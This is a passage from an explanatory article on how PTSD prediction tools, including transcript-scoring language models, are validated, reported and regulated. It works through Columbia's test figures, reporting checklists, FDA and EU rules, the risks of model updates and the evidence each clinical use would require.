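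Columbia reports that 90% of the patients whom the algorithm flagged went on to have long-lasting symptoms. This figure comes from an easier test than it seems, on 93 of the 221. The researchers compared the 38 people whose symptoms never went away with the 55 who had few symptoms all year, and left out everyone in between. These counts fit the published results:

| | Lasting symptoms | Few symptoms all year | Total |
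|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Cleared | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| Total | 38 | 55 | 93 |

Columbia University Irving Medical Center also writes that 29% of the patients predicted to have few or no symptoms developed lasting ones. By these counts, the share was 17% (11 of 63). The 29% is almost certainly the share of patients with lasting symptoms whom the algorithm missed (11 of 38).

An emergency department can't leave out the patients in between, because nobody yet knows who they are. When the researchers tested how well a version of the algorithm separated the 38 from all the other New York patients, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 in the easier test. Judging by the other published figures, slightly under 40% of the people it flagged had lasting symptoms. That is far below 90%, but it could still be useful.

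The researchers also found that some patients at the second site, in New York, got steadily worse over the year, a pattern they had not found in the Atlanta group. The held-out test in Atlanta had been too small to be much use. For the harder task, it included 57 people, only six of them with lasting symptoms, and gave an AUC of 0.59, which would have suggested that the algorithm hardly worked.

In the easier New York test, the algorithm's AUC was 0.72 with routine medical records alone and 0.86 with the addition of four questions about how the patient felt. Developers of software that analyses patients' speech should have to show that it adds something beyond what four questions like these provide.

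Schultebraucks said the model still needed testing in larger samples before general use. The model applies only to patients who have had blood taken, and the team judged symptoms by questionnaire rather than by clinical interview.

### How most PTSD models are tested

Few models are tested at a second site. In *A systematic review of machine learning findings in PTSD*, Blekic, D'Hondt and colleagues examined 30 studies with 12,908 participants. Four studies tested a model on an external sample, eight used a held-out set, and four didn't specify how they had validated their models. Using PROBAST, a standard tool for judging prediction studies, the reviewers found a risk of bias in many of the studies. The reviewers include Schultebraucks, who works in the field.

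The studies' average AUC was high, at 0.84, but researchers usually reported their best-performing model, and most of the scores come from the same people, or at least the same hospital, as the training data. One model explained 9% of the variance in symptoms with one method of cross-validation and 21% after the researchers switched to another. Because a technical choice can more than double a result, readers need to know who made it and when.

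Most of the models that Blekic and colleagues reviewed used information other than speech, such as blood samples or brain scans, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well transcript tools work. The weaknesses in testing also apply to transcript tools, because they result from small samples and the freedom to try many models on the same data.

### Reporting standards and regulation

Several checklists are designed to expose such problems. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any prediction model, including where the participants came from, how the team handled missing data and how well the model performed in different groups. STARD-AI (2025) lists what to report in studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the tool that Blekic and colleagues used, and helps readers judge whether the choice of participants, predictors, outcome or analysis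 could have biased the results and whether the study applies to their own patients.

Full reporting under the TRIPOD+AI checklist lets readers spot a study's weaknesses, such as a model tested on only 38 people, but it doesn't fix them. Even small details can matter. Kaliosis and colleagues excluded the language models' answers that were so badly formatted that the software could not recover a score, which were fewer than 0.5% of the total. Excluding them is harmless in a study, but a clinic needs a plan for patients who get no score.

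In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease. A 2016 law exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The case for exempting a tool is stronger if it quotes the patient's remarks about nightmares than if it outputs a number calculated from averaged embeddings.

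EU medical device rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, also treats AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

Neither system normally requires a trial showing that screening software improves patients' health, so approval alone would not show that it does. A family doctor who pastes a transcript into a general-purpose chatbot and asks about PTSD is using a tool that no regulator has assessed for that purpose.

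### When the software changes

A transcript tool depends on a language model, a prompt and transcription software, and a company can change any of them at any time, whereas a questionnaire stays the same until someone rewrites it. Kaliosis and colleagues showed how much the model version can matter by testing two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Estimates from the version trained to follow instructions had a correlation of 0.426 with PCL scores and an average error of 10.95 points. Estimates from the base version had a correlation of 0.147 and an average error of 31.79 points.

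Nobody would choose the basic version for a clinic, but smaller changes can also make scores less accurate. With three worked examples added to its prompt, GPT-4o mini still ranked people about as well as before (the correlation was 0.331 without the examples and 0.301 with them), but its average error rose from 13.66 points to 22.75.

A shift like that can greatly change how many patients a cut-off selects. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone with an estimated PCL score of 44 or more, and its patients' estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The clinic would follow up about 8% of patients. If an update added nine points to every estimate, the clinic would follow up about 31%. The AUC would not change, so a company that checked only the AUC would report that the update was safe.

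More accurate transcription software can cause the same problem. If a new program stops dropping the word "don't", scores for people who deny symptoms should fall. A cut-off chosen with the old transcripts may then be too high, and the clinic would miss more cases even though its scores were more accurate.

Because a full new study for every update would be impractical, developers could keep a library of recordings from people who have had a CAPS-5 interview and score all of them with both the old and new versions. They could then count how many people cross the cut-off, and in which direction, before the update affects any patient. They would need to keep the library away from whoever writes the prompts, since tuning a prompt to those recordings would invalidate the check. They would also need to add new recordings from time to time, as patients and interview questions change.

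The FDA similarly lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and then make those changes without a new application. This works only if the manufacturer knows when a change has happened, so a medical tool should run on a fixed version of its language model, with a contract that keeps that version available.

### What each use requires

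The amount of confirmation a tool needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | Confirmation needed | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups in research | A later sample from the population under study | Preregistered models in 346 responders |
| Prompting a questionnaire | Tests against the CAPS-5 in ordinary patients at more than one site, and a comparison with giving everyone the questionnaire | None in primary care |
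| Ruling PTSD out | The same, with enough cases to show that the tool misses very few | None in primary care |
| Guiding treatment | A randomised trial | None |

Research is the easiest case, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a large group. Stony Brook's models are probably already good enough for studies of 9/11 responders that compare, for example, average PTSD severity between two occupations. Researchers would still have to check that the models don't score one occupation higher just because of how its members talk.

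A fair number of false alarms is acceptable if the tool only prompts a questionnaire, since each one means the patient answers five questions. It is harder to show that the tool is worth having. If a clinic can give the PC-PTSD-5 to everyone, the tool has to find people the questionnaire would miss, or save enough effort to justify its cost and the loss of privacy.

Ruling PTSD out is more dangerous, because nobody checks the patients whom the tool clears. Suppose a clinic wants no more than 2% of cleared patients to have PTSD. If 100 of 1,000 patients have PTSD and the tool's specificity is 60%, it can miss at most 11 cases, so its sensitivity must be at least 89%. A study in which the tool caught 95 of 100 cases would only just establish this, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. Those 100 cases would also have to include people who say very little, whom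 studies of long interviews tend to leave out.

Using language scores to guide treatment needs the most confirmation. Son and colleagues suggest that signs of low social support in a patient's language might point towards group therapy, and signs of unhelpful thinking towards cognitive behavioural therapy. To test that, researchers would have to assign some patients to treatment using the language scores and others in the usual way, then compare their outcomes. Studying patients in only one kind of therapy isn't enough. Leska and colleagues analysed only people who had completed written therapy, although the trial they drew on also offered a second kind. The people who wrote more about death may have been likely to improve in either.
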